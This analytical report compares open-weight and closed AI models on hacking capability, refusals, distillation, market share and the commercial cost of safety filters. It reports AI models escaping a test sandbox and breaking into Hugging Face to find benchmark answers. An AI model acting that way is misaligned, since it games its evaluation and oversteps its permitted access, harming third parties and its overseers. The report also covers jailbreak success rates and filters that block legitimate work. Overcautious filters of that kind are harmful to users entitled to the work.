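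General science tests are a poor substitute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 91.4 per cent and Opus 4.8 90.9 per cent. When every strong model scores above 90, the test is no longer useful for comparing them. Its questions are also multiple-choice, whereas making a pathogen takes practical laboratory skill. CAISI did ask GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it measured how readily and fully the model answered, not whether the answers were correct.

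Limits on biology may therefore be protecting against something that open-weight models still can't do, or they may already be obsolete. How far open-weight models lag in hacking is a weak guide to which is true, because a developer can let a model practise hacking millions of times on a computer that checks the result, but can't do the same with laboratory work.

### How much less do open-weight models refuse?

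SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with both harmless and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

CAISI's results are more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 requests for help with hacking, each of which had an openly malicious purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and its answers tended to become less detailed. But it never refused when given ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, which state no malicious purpose.

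The two sets of findings are consistent if GLM-5.2's refusals depend mainly on what users say they intend. Such refusals would protect against people who announce a crime, but very little against people who describe the same work neutrally. Kimi K3 didn't refuse to build exploits or attack the simulated network either. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of the British institute's short tasks, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

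GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. Open-weight developers evidently differ in how much they train their models to refuse.

GLM-5.3 had some safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular's 13 attack scenarios met no refusals. But some closed models are less resistant than Claude was in Anthropic's tests. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

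CAISI tested refusals in the American models as the public gets them, with any classifiers running, while GLM-5.2's refusals depended on its training alone. The comparisons fairly reflect what users encounter in practice, but they don't show that Z.ai trained its model less carefully, since a closed model without its filters might also refuse much less.

In the capability tests, by contrast, CAISI and the British institute switched off the American models' filters to find out what the models could do at their best. The lags in cyber skill therefore make open-weight models look less useful than they are to someone without vetted access. If Fable 5 passes a request for an exploit to a weaker model, while GLM-5.3 attempts the task itself, the user may get better help from GLM-5.3 despite its lower score. An open-weight model that trails by half a year can still be the best one available to the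 public for the tasks that a limit covers.

### Does distillation explain the short lag?

American developers attribute the short lag partly to distillation of their models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for distillation. It did not name Z.ai.

Copying a strong model's answers could plausibly save a developer a lot of time. The answers are worked examples of how to write a program or carry out a long task, and collecting them takes far less work than discovering the same methods by trial and error. But evidence that a company collected answers doesn't establish how much they improved its model. To measure that, an outsider would need to compare the model with a version trained without those answers, which only the developer could make.

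GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to separate the causes. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai says every improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model's behaviour. Copied answers are most useful at this stage, but a model can also learn by practice during it. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments. Such practice doesn't need another company's model, because a computer can check whether an exploit works.

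Z.ai would also have struggled to copy Mythos Preview directly, because Anthropic never sold it to the public. Z.ai could have learned general programming skills from other Claude or GPT models, but their filters block much of the hacking itself. Distillation probably shortens the lag in programming and other widely sold skills, but it is a less convincing explanation for how quickly exploit-building spread.

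Developers have nevertheless made copying harder. Anthropic said in February that it had built classifiers to detect mass collection of Claude's answers, tightened its checks on the types of account that copiers had abused, and begun sharing warning signs with other companies. It said it was also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for ordinary customers.

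It is too early to say whether this works. If the measures work, the lag should eventually grow, but the estimates from July and October 2026 used different tests, so comparing them can't show a change of a month or two. Countermeasures also can't undo earlier copying, since a developer keeps the answers it has collected. And once a company can produce a skill through its own training, it no longer needs anyone else's model to improve that skill.

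## Do customers move when a cheaper model is good enough?

A closed developer can lose customers over price and quality even if it never blocks a request. In December 2025 open-weight models processed between a quarter and a third of the tokens on OpenRouter, although they cost far less than closed models of similar ability. By late November 2026 they processed more than three-quarters. Closed developers still received most of the money customers spent there, and that revenue was several times what it had been in January. Customers have moved a lot of cheap, high-volume work to open-weight models, but they still pay closed developers for most of their expensive work.

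### What the demand estimates measure

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, mostly in the year to November 2025. They work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They could see which model handled each request, how long the request was and what it cost, but not its text. On the trend line across models, a 10 per cent lower average price paid went with only about 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more total use, a price elasticity of about −0.06.

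That figure doesn't show what would happen if a developer changed its price, because the line compares different models and the expensive ones tend to be better. Suppose a closed model costs ten times as much as an open-weight one but gets the same amount of use because it writes better code. A line through those two points is flat, yet many of the closed model's customers might still leave if its price doubled. Developers also set prices with demand in mind. A developer that is losing users may cut its price, so low prices and low use appear together. Both effects make customers look less sensitive to price than they are.

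Demirer and colleagues came closer to a causal estimate by comparing hosts that sell the same open-weight model. Since the weights are identical, differences in use mostly reflect price, speed and reliability. They fitted an equation of this form to 32,539 daily observations:

ln(tokens sold) = b × ln(price) + speed, delay and maximum text length + fixed effects

Fixed effects are separate allowances for each day, model or host that absorb differences the other terms miss. With an allowance for the date alone, b was −0.55. Adding one for each model roughly doubled it, to −1.08, so the first estimate had missed about half of the response by ignoring differences in quality between models. In the strictest version, b was −1.11, which means a host whose price was 1 per cent lower sold about 1.1 per cent more tokens.

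This estimate still doesn't measure how readily a closed developer's customers would switch models. Changing hosts takes almost no work, while changing models means testing the new one and often rewriting instructions. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many customers, partly on price, so some of the measured price sensitivity comes from the software. And because the estimate relies on day-to-day price changes, it would miss a company that switches after three months of testing. The first two problems probably make customers look more sensitive to price than they are, and the third makes them look less sensitive.

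*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis (Lisk, 2026), estimates how customers switch among open-weight and closed models when prices change. The prices of individual models hardly changed between August 2025 and February 2026, so Lisk grouped each developer's models into flagship, mid-range and cheap products, whose average prices moved more. Lisk estimated that, among 20 such products, when the price of one rose by 10 per cent, the use of another rose by about 1.3 per cent on average if both were open-weight or both were closed. If one was open-weight and the other closed, the rise was less than 0.1 per cent.

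So customers who left a closed product over its price mostly seem to have chosen another closed product. The ratio of about 15 to 1 between the two effects was stable when Lisk varied the assumptions moderately. The overall price elasticity was less stable, changing from −0.78 in the main version to −1.10 when Lisk assumed a smaller total market. A group's average price also falls when its customers choose cheaper models within it, so some of the price changes were changes in demand. The data end in February 2026, just as American companies were starting to use Chinese models heavily.

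### Did new models take customers or create new use?

A cheap model can become popular without taking any work from an expensive one. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, examined how use of existing models on OpenRouter changed when a new one appeared. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, while use of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable, soon overtook all the models Fradkin compared it with in use, yet their use did not visibly fall. It seems to have attracted work that nobody had sent to OpenRouter before. A large app joining OpenRouter in the same week could produce the same pattern, so these case studies are only suggestive.

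Fradkin also found customers paying more for a model that did worse on a benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60 per cent on a programming test with extended reasoning turned off. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73 per cent. Claude was still the most used model in two popular programming apps, Cline and Roo Code. Perhaps it was better in ways the test didn't measure, or the apps worked better with it, or programmers were used to it.

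Both apps sent work to several models, but this is less common among companies. In the Azure records that Demirer and colleagues examined, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to about 50 per cent in mid-2025. Most of those firms still sent over 90 per cent of their work to a single model, and the economists interpret the rest as experimentation. But a firm that has tried a second model has already done some of the work needed to switch.

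Aubakirova and colleagues argue that the first model to solve a difficult problem keeps its customers, because they build their systems around it. Their best evidence is that about 40 per cent of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later, a much higher share than among people who started later. But even in this group, about 60 per cent had stopped. Many of them may have moved to a newer Claude model, as happened with Claude 3.7.

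Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, then fell back to 25 per cent by December. They attribute the fall to popular closed models from xAI, notably Grok Code Fast 1, which was cheap and fast. Customers were evidently willing to switch for a low price and didn't much mind whether the model was open.

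### The shift of 2026

American companies sent 4.5 per cent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025. From 8 February 2026 into the summer, according to Quartz, the share was above 30 per cent every week and peaked at 46 per cent. The table uses estimates of weekly use by all OpenRouter customers from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at the Bank of Italy. The four American developers are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

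| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models from the four American developers, trillion tokens | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

In the six months to July, use of these closed models almost tripled, while use of everything else grew more than fifteenfold. The closed developers lost share because they won only about a sixth of the new use. Some customers certainly left, but added use by others more than made up for the loss.

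The shift continued into the autumn. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens on the platform rose from 31 per cent in the first week of December 2025 to 78 per cent in the week of 23 November 2026. A single DeepSeek model processed 65 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The shift also appeared on a similar service run by the software company Vercel, where open-weight models processed 56 per cent of tokens in August, their first majority, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

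Closed models still take nearly three-quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter, which implies that customers pay roughly eight to ten times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones. Total spending on the platform grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November, so closed models' income from it would have grown about sixfold even if they had taken all of the spending in January. DeepSeek's models lead the platform by volume, but the company's revenue from all its business was only about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026, although that was ten times its revenue for the whole of 2025.

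Agents explain much of the difference between token volume and spending, because they constantly reread text. OpenRouter classifies accounts by how they behave, and those that behave like agents sent 79 per cent of tokens in November, up from 19 per cent in December 2025. Their average request in October contained 86,200 tokens, 24 times as many as requests from accounts that behaved like people. In early November they paid an average of $0.12 per million tokens, compared with $0.41 for the human-like accounts. Customers would probably not have run much of this work at closed-model prices, so its volume is a poor measure of how much business closed developers have lost.

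We can't estimate an elasticity from the 2026 figures either. Between January and November, the average price per token fell by 84 per cent and the number of paid tokens rose 52-fold. If the fall in price alone had caused the increase, the elasticity would be about −2, many times the figure from the flat line. But in the same months open-weight models improved and agents became able to work unattended, and both changes would have increased use even if prices had stayed the same.

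### Which companies have switched?

Few companies have said publicly that they use Chinese models, and only one of the best-known cases clearly replaced a closed model outright.

| Company | What it did | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Lindy, a maker of AI agents | Moved all its Claude requests to DeepSeek | Complete replacement |
| Thomson Reuters | Moved document review from Claude to its own model, adapted from Alibaba's Qwen | Some tasks |
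| Harvey, a maker of legal software | Built a new model on Kimi K3 after years of customising closed ones | At least one model |
| Cursor, a maker of programming tools | Used a Kimi model to help build its coding agent, Composer 2 | One product |
| DoorDash | Adopted a Moonshot AI model | Undisclosed |
| Airbnb and Siemens | Experimented with models from Alibaba and DeepSeek | Trials |

Lindy's chief executive, Flo Crivello, told CNBC that costs crashed "to the ground" after the move and forecast savings of millions of dollars within months. This is good evidence that a whole company can switch quickly when model costs are a large part of its expenses, but we can learn little from it about whether Lindy's customers got equally good results.

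For Thomson Reuters, Harvey and DoorDash, open-weight models were apparently more than cheap substitutes that were just good enough. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that Thomson Reuters and Harvey both trained an open-weight model further for legal work. Harvey says the result beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks, although that is the company's own comparison. DoorDash's technology chief, Andy Fang, cited "better quality" as well as lower cost.

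Yasir Atalan, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned against treating such cases as a wholesale switch. In Sataua (2026), *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models*, he describes companies that try an open-weight model for one task and keep Claude for another. Most of the cases in the table fit this pattern. The cases are also a biased sample, because companies rarely announce that they tested a cheap model and rejected it.

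### Why has most of the spending stayed?

The financial software company Ramp tracks what its business customers pay for AI. Nolan reports that in July 2026, 6.1 per cent of those that bought any AI paid a platform that serves open-weight models, up from 4.5 per cent in January. Anthropic's share of businesses rose to 43.5 per cent in July and OpenAI's to 39.7 per cent. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on either company. Ramp's count would miss firms that run open-weight models on their own machines, so it probably understates how widely the models are used. Even so, the figures make it unlikely that most businesses had switched by the summer.

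Customers were economising, but often stayed with the same developer. Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive public model at the time, accounted for only 6 per cent of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4 per cent of their spending there. The rest went to other Claude models. Kharazian concludes that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough, though for most of these customers the cheaper one was still a closed model.

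Switching models involves much more than paying a different price for tokens. Taboga notes that a company that uses a coding agent has connected it to its software, set its permissions and tuned its tests and instructions to one model's behaviour. The company also depends on someone to keep the service running. Days after Kimi K3 appeared, Moonshot AI paused new subscriptions because it had run short of computing capacity. Other hosts could offer the model once Moonshot published the weights, but customers who needed it that week had to wait.

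Many customers also worry about security and where a model comes from. Snehal Antani, the chief executive of the security firm Horizon3.ai, argues that startups using Chinese models risk exposing their code and their users' data to foreign surveillance. The American government put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in 2025. The surveillance risk depends mainly on where the model runs. A company that hosts the model itself, or buys it from an American host, doesn't have to send any data to China. Hosting the model this way doesn't remove flaws in the model itself, and it may not satisfy a bank or hospital that needs audits, guarantees about data and a supplier it can hold liable. Taboga points out that a downloaded file provides none of these.

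Even so, a model's Chinese origin does not always rule it out. Thomson Reuters and Harvey both built on Chinese models, although they sell to lawyers, who have strict duties of confidentiality. Their customers deal with a supplier they already know, which may matter more to them than who trained the original weights.

These obstacles are weaker on OpenRouter than elsewhere, which is one reason its figures overstate how far the whole market has moved. Many of its customers presumably joined because they wanted to be able to switch. In 2025 they were disproportionately young companies and app developers, which have little in common with a hospital's purchasing department. Programming made up nearly half of recent use in Demirer and colleagues' data, and Aubakirova and colleagues found that more than half of open-weight use was role-play and storytelling.

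According to Yicai Global, the platform's figures leave out sales through developers' own services and the big clouds, consumer apps, and models that companies run on their own premises. A company that has settled on Claude, for example, will often buy directly from Anthropic and so not appear in the data. Omitting such customers makes the open-weight share look too high, although omitting self-hosted models has the opposite effect. Ramp's figures suggest that the first error is much larger.

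### Who leaves first?

Economic theory predicts which customers a cheap rival will attract. *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026) describes a model by Alex Smolin, Dirk Bergemann and Alessandro Bonatti in which a developer can't observe what each customer uses AI for or how much the work is worth. But under the model's assumptions, the developer can summarise a customer's many tasks by a single number, the customer's overall demand for computing. The developer therefore offers a menu of plans, and customers reveal their demand by choosing one.

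When a cheap open-weight model appears, customers who place a low value on AI choose it, while those who place a high value on AI stay with the closed premium model. Customers in the middle might leave the premium model or split their work between the two. The premium model's developer does best by cutting prices for this middle group.

A simpler calculation gives the same order of departure. Suppose a completed task is worth v dollars to a customer. The closed model completes it with probability q₁ at a cost of p₁, and the open-weight model with probability q₂ at a cost of p₂. If the closed model is better, the customer gains by staying when

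v > (p₁ − p₂) / (q₁ − q₂)

With caching, the programming task priced earlier cost $3.96 on Fable 5.2 and $0.27 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. At invented success rates of 90 per cent for Fable and 80 per cent for DeepSeek, Fable is worth its higher price only if the customer values a success at more than about $37. That threshold is far above the value of sorting a customer's email and far below the value of repairing a fault that has stopped a factory. It would double to about $74 if DeepSeek's success rate rose to 85 per cent, or fall to about $17 if Fable's price halved instead.

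The threshold rises without limit as the two success rates converge, so a closed developer can't rely on high-value customers indefinitely. Once the models are equally good, customers' only reasons to stay are switching costs, service and trust. Until then, a small difference in quality can justify a large difference in price, particularly if a failed attempt does damage as well as wasting money.

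OpenAI cut prices in July 2026 but not for its strongest model, which fits the prediction about prices. On OpenRouter, open-weight models account for most of the tokens but less than half of the spending, which fits the prediction about customers.

Harvey and Thomson Reuters fit the model less well. It predicts that they would be among the last to move, because legal work is valuable. They were able to move because they had the data and engineers to retrain an open-weight model for their own tasks. If Harvey's results are right, its new model does those tasks better than the closed models do, so a price cut alone would be unlikely to bring the work back.

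## Do legitimate users leave because of the limits themselves?

Some legitimate users switch models because of safety limits. But most of the evidence is testimony, and much of it comes from people who switched only for the blocked work or only said they would leave. In the best-documented case, closed models blocked a security team's requests to analyse evidence it needed to investigate a break-in.

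### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face is an American company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 its staff found an intruder in the company's internal systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the intruder was an AI agent that ran the whole operation itself. The agent had taken tens of thousands of actions and reached some internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use.

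The staff wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the agent had done and when, which credentials it had touched, and which traces were decoys. They first tried leading closed models through the developers' commercial services. But the analysis meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' filters blocked it. Hugging Face wrote that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the days it would usually have taken.

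Running the model in house also kept the attacker's data, including the credentials in it, inside the company. For both reasons, Hugging Face advises other defenders to test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Hugging Face did not name the closed models, and later accounts differ on how many there were. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, refers to a single American company, while Hugging Face wrote of several models and providers. The number matters because if only one provider blocked the logs, another closed model might have processed them.

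When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it didn't know which model was responsible and suggested either a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open-weight one. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, had carried out the attack together. OpenAI had been measuring their hacking ability on ExploitGym, with its usual filters off and the models' refusals reduced. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how well product limits stop outside attackers, because OpenAI had weakened the limits itself.

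OpenAI also said that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme. The programme had existed since February, so Hugging Face could perhaps have joined before the attack. Once an attack has begun, there is little time to apply. This intrusion lasted about four days, according to Rob T. Lee, who wrote about it for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Anthropic now aims to decide on defenders' applications within two days, about half that time. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident for corporate security chiefs, advises them to prepare and test an open-weight model in advance rather than rely on an exception process as their fallback.

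Hugging Face tried closed models first and switched when the filters blocked its work. That order makes this stronger evidence than most, because neither the price of closed models nor the need to send data outside the company had deterred it from trying them.

But Hugging Face has a stake in this debate and isn't a typical customer. Its business depends on open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has opposed restrictions on them (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). It also had the skills and hardware to switch at short notice, which Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, says most organisations lack. Hugging Face moved only one job. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that it gave up closed models for its other work, and within days it had accepted access to OpenAI's.

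### Staying with a closed developer

Many people whose legitimate work runs into a limit evidently put up with it. The rest have four main options, some of which hurt the developer much more than others.

| Response | What the user gives up | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Apply for vetted access | Some privacy, and time spent waiting | Only the cost of vetting |
| Use an older closed model | The newest abilities | Some revenue, if the older model is cheaper |
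| Change to another closed provider | Time spent testing and adapting | The blocked work, or the whole account |
| Move to open weights | Often some ability, and time spent setting up | The blocked work, or the whole account |

Many of the complaints concern Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 with deliberately broad filters. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, as saying that the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, who works at an AI security startup, found that asking for secure code could trigger a switch to the older Opus 4.8, but he thought it sensible to start too strict and relax the filters later. The article doesn't quote either of them as having stopped using Claude. Andrej Karpathy, who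 had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to Fortune (2026).

The false positives also affected people whose work had nothing to do with security. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one user reported that logs from a home automation system kept triggering the filter. Another asked Fable to identify a fungus on a houseplant, and Opus answered instead, so the user lost very little.

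Some security professionals deliberately choose an older model. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* that he still used Opus 4.6 for security work because the filters on newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. In government tests, GLM-5.2 had roughly matched Opus 4.6 at hacking and cost less, so Krell might have got similar help from it for less money. He didn't explain why he stayed with Claude, but familiarity and the trouble of switching are plausible reasons.

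When a filter blocks a request, Fable falls back to another model, which makes the filter much less likely to drive customers away. According to Anthropic, blocked requests about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8, and those about biology or building frontier AI systems go to Opus 5.

Take the invented success rates from the previous section, 90 per cent for the closed model and 80 per cent for the open-weight one. Suppose a filter blocks a share r of a customer's tasks. If the blocked tasks get no answer, the closed model's success rate is

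0.9 × (1 − r)

This falls to 80 per cent when the filter blocks one task in nine, and the customer then has no reason to pay extra for the closed model. Now suppose the blocked tasks go to an older model that succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The success rate becomes

0.9 × (1 − r) + 0.7 × r

The filter would now have to block half of the tasks to cancel the closed model's advantage. A team that analyses malware all day might have that many blocked, but a company that mostly drafts contracts almost certainly wouldn't.

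Biologists are the users most likely to run into Fable's limits. In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Even after narrowing the filter, it said that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development", and it still advises against using the model for such work. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports that a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling triggered the filter in new sessions by typing only "Hello". The filter may have been reacting to files or stored memory, which it also checks.

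None of these accounts describes a biologist moving to open weights. One likely reason is that Opus 5 still answers many of the blocked questions, while nobody has established how good open-weight models are at professional biology. Biologists can also apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved users access to several Claude models, including Mythos, with looser biology limits.

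Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher at a non-profit, argues in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that Anthropic should have offered academics and non-profit staff a similar route to using Fable without its limits on AI research. He kept using the model because he could now tell when it was restricting him. Anthropic had previously weakened answers without telling users, which damaged his trust more than an open restriction would have. A commenter who builds AI models of genomes, and so risked triggering two filters, wrote that they wouldn't even try Fable.

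### Leaving over filters or identity checks

Clear cases of people moving to another closed provider because of a filter are hard to find. The leading closed models have similar limits, so there may be little to gain from switching. Soni and Singh report for Reuters that GPT-5.6 Sol also has protections designed to block cyber work. One Hacker News user planned to wait, predicting that a competitor would release an equally powerful model with fewer limits within months. If there is little to gain from switching to another closed model, customers who leave over limits may behave differently from those who leave over price. Lisk's estimates suggest that most who leave over price choose another closed product.

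Identity checks have produced more explicit threats to leave. In June 2026 the developer Andrew Marble decided to stop using the top closed models because Anthropic was starting to ask some users for identification. In *There is minimal downside to switching to open models*, Marble (2026) expected a short-term loss of productivity but hoped it would be small, since open models were only a few months behind. He had experimented with them for years and already had the tools to run them.

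Marble's account also shows why others might hesitate to switch. He wouldn't send clients' confidential data to most third-party hosts, and he said self-hosting was at least two of expensive, complicated and slow. For someone with these concerns, privacy counts both for and against open weights. Self-hosting avoids the identity check and keeps data in-house, but using a host, which is cheaper, means trusting another company with that data. Marble wrote just before making the move, so he couldn't yet say how well it had worked.

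In a long Hacker News thread about Anthropic's identity checks, many users said they would leave Claude, but fewer said they had. One European user said they would stop using Claude if asked for ID. An American said they would go no further than the 4.8 models. Another user planned to upload a driving licence and continue paying $200 a month, citing laziness. A fourth was tempted by GLM-5.2 but stayed because Claude's flat monthly subscription was worth far more to them than the same money spent on individual requests.

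Two other events that month make the thread hard to interpret. The US government had used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5, which lasted until the end of June, and Chinese developers had just cut their prices. One user had moved entirely to the cheaper Chinese models and noticed no difference in coding ability. Several people outside the United States were angrier about losing access to Fable than about the ID check. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic's page about the checks had been online since April.

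An identity check can put more of a customer's spending at risk than a filter does. A filter blocks individual requests, so a customer can keep using the closed model for everything else. For security teams that can't host a leading model themselves, Cisco Talos recommends pairing a closed model with a program that detects refusals and sends those requests to a smaller, unrestricted model that the team controls. The closed model's developer then loses only the requests it chose to block. But a customer who objects to an identity check on principle may take all their work elsewhere.

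Vetted access programmes win back security professionals by verifying who they are, but this doesn't work for users like Marble, who refuse identity checks. Companies with secret data face a related problem, because Anthropic's programme usually requires members to let it retain their data. If Hugging Face had been a member, its logs might have passed the filter, but it would still have had to send them outside its own systems.

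Limits on AI researchers may affect the supply of open-weight models as well as the demand for them. Lambert wrote that Anthropic's approach had made him more determined to keep open AI research viable. If other researchers respond the same way, a closed developer could lose little revenue from them and still face stronger open-weight competitors.

Vetting people for security or biology work does not help users of adult and companion products, and the company behind the app often chooses the model for them. Role-play and storytelling make up a large share of open-weight use on OpenRouter, as we would expect if refusals had pushed these products towards open weights. But role-play includes ordinary games and fiction, and long conversations use many tokens, so low prices could also explain this.

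### Separating limits from price and privacy

People who move to a self-hosted open-weight model usually get fewer refusals and more privacy, and may also save money. They can truthfully give any of these as their reason for leaving, so asking them won't establish which one was decisive. Limits can also directly raise what customers pay. Anthropic charges for some biology and AI-development requests that its filters stop before the model has answered, so when a filter blocks one of these by mistake, the customer loses time and still pays.

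Businesses often don't mention refusals when they explain their interest in open models. Fierce Network's *How should enterprises and telcos think about open weight AI?* cites executives who see the main advantages as cost, control over data and bargaining power with suppliers. Fitz Nowlan, a vice-president at the software company SmartBear, told IT Brew the attractions were lower cost, faster responses and less risk of depending on an AI lab that might build a competing product. This is unsurprising, since most companies' work seldom triggers a safety filter. Security firms and laboratories might answer differently.

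The aggregate figures don't suggest that many customers left either. In Ramp's data, Anthropic's share of businesses was still rising in July 2026, the month after Fable's troubled launch. Limits may still have slowed that growth, and losing a few hundred security teams would barely change the total. The popularity of GLM-5.2 is also weak evidence that limits drive users away. Soni and Singh report that it had climbed OpenRouter's charts since June, helped by its low cost and strong coding ability, so it was already gaining users before Hugging Face's disclosure.

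No survey appears to have separated the effects of price, privacy and refusals on users' decisions to leave. The SANS Institute's 2026 survey of 536 security and IT practitioners found that 61 per cent used AI in red-team work, which is among the work that filters restrict most. This shows plenty of demand, but the figure doesn't distinguish closed models from open ones.

Anthropic's own change to its biology filter could provide a better test. On 6 August it narrowed the filter in its own apps and on its own platform, and said that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds would follow. For a time, customers on different platforms had the same model with different filters. A researcher with access to the usage records could calculate, for each platform,

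g = growth in use by biologists − growth in use by other customers

and then subtract g on the clouds from g on Anthropic's platform. The first subtraction removes anything that affected all customers of a platform, such as a price cut or an outage. The second removes anything that affected biologists everywhere, such as a conference deadline. What remains is an estimate of how much use the broader filter had been suppressing.

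This would work only if the cloud providers lagged long enough for customers to react. It would also miss biologists who had already left and never heard about the change. To find out whether the missing use had gone to open-weight models, the researcher would need records of the same customers' use across developers. OpenRouter has such records for its own customers, but those customers are unusually willing to switch.

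A survey could also cover privacy and identity checks if it asked people to choose between products instead of asking for their reasons. Each security professional or biologist would see pairs of imaginary AI services that differed in price, success rate, the share of legitimate requests blocked, whether data left the company and whether the user had to show ID. The researcher would vary these features independently, then estimate from the choices how much extra people would pay to avoid each drawback. For example, if respondents minded one more refusal per hundred tasks as much as a 5 per cent price rise, a closed developer could compare the cost of a strict filter with that of a price cut. People may overstate how readily they would leave, so the researcher should check the answers against what customers did after the August change.

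## Do companies keep limits that cost them sales?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI mostly kept their limits on the most dangerous uses. They flagged fewer harmless requests by mistake and limited some abilities to vetted users, and OpenAI tightened its limits on hacking. Anthropic lost the US Defense Department as a customer because it refused to drop two bans. Its biggest retreat was withdrawing a promise about future models, because it expected that rivals wouldn't make the same sacrifice.

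### When does a limit lose a customer?

Suppose a firm can use either a closed model or an open-weight one. It stays with the closed model if

closed value − closed price − loss from limits > open value − open price − switching cost

All amounts are in dollars a month, so the firm spreads any one-off switching cost over the months it expects to use the new model.

Suppose a closed model is worth $10,000 a month to a firm and costs $2,000. An open-weight model is worth $7,000 and costs $300, and switching to it costs $500. Without limits, the firm gains $8,000 a month from the closed model and would gain $6,200 from the open-weight one. A limit that costs the firm $1,000 in blocked work reduces its gain from the closed model to $7,000, so the firm still keeps the closed model.

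Then a better open-weight model appears, worth $8,500 to the firm. Switching to it would bring a gain of $7,700. That is more than the firm gets from the closed model with the limit, but less than the $8,000 it would get from the closed model without the limit. The developer loses the customer because of the limit, even though it hasn't changed the limit or the price.

Rearranging the inequality gives the largest loss from limits that a customer will tolerate:

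tolerable loss = (closed value − open value) − (closed price − open price) + switching cost

The most a limit could cost the firm before it switched was $1,800 a month with the older open-weight model, and is $300 with the newer one. At these prices, it equals $8,800 minus the monthly value of the open-weight model. A limit that costs the firm $1,000 a month therefore determines whether it leaves only while the open-weight model is worth between $7,800 and $8,800. If the open-weight model is worth less than that, the firm stays despite the limit, and if it is worth more, the firm leaves even if the developer removes the limit. Only a lower price or a better model would then keep it. For a firm that loses $20 a month to a filter, the range is $8,780 to $8,800, so the filter will almost never be the reason it leaves.

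Customers can also split their work between the two models, as Hugging Face did, which reduces the loss on both sides.

### Which limits should last?

A filter's monthly cost to a customer is the number of requests the customer makes, multiplied by the share wrongly blocked and the cost of each wrong block. A customer that makes 5,000 requests a month, with 2 per cent wrongly blocked at $10 each, loses $1,000. If the developer cut false positives by 85 per cent, the loss would fall to $150, and the firm in the example would stay with the developer even though the better open-weight model was available. A fallback also reduces the loss by lowering the cost of each wrong block.

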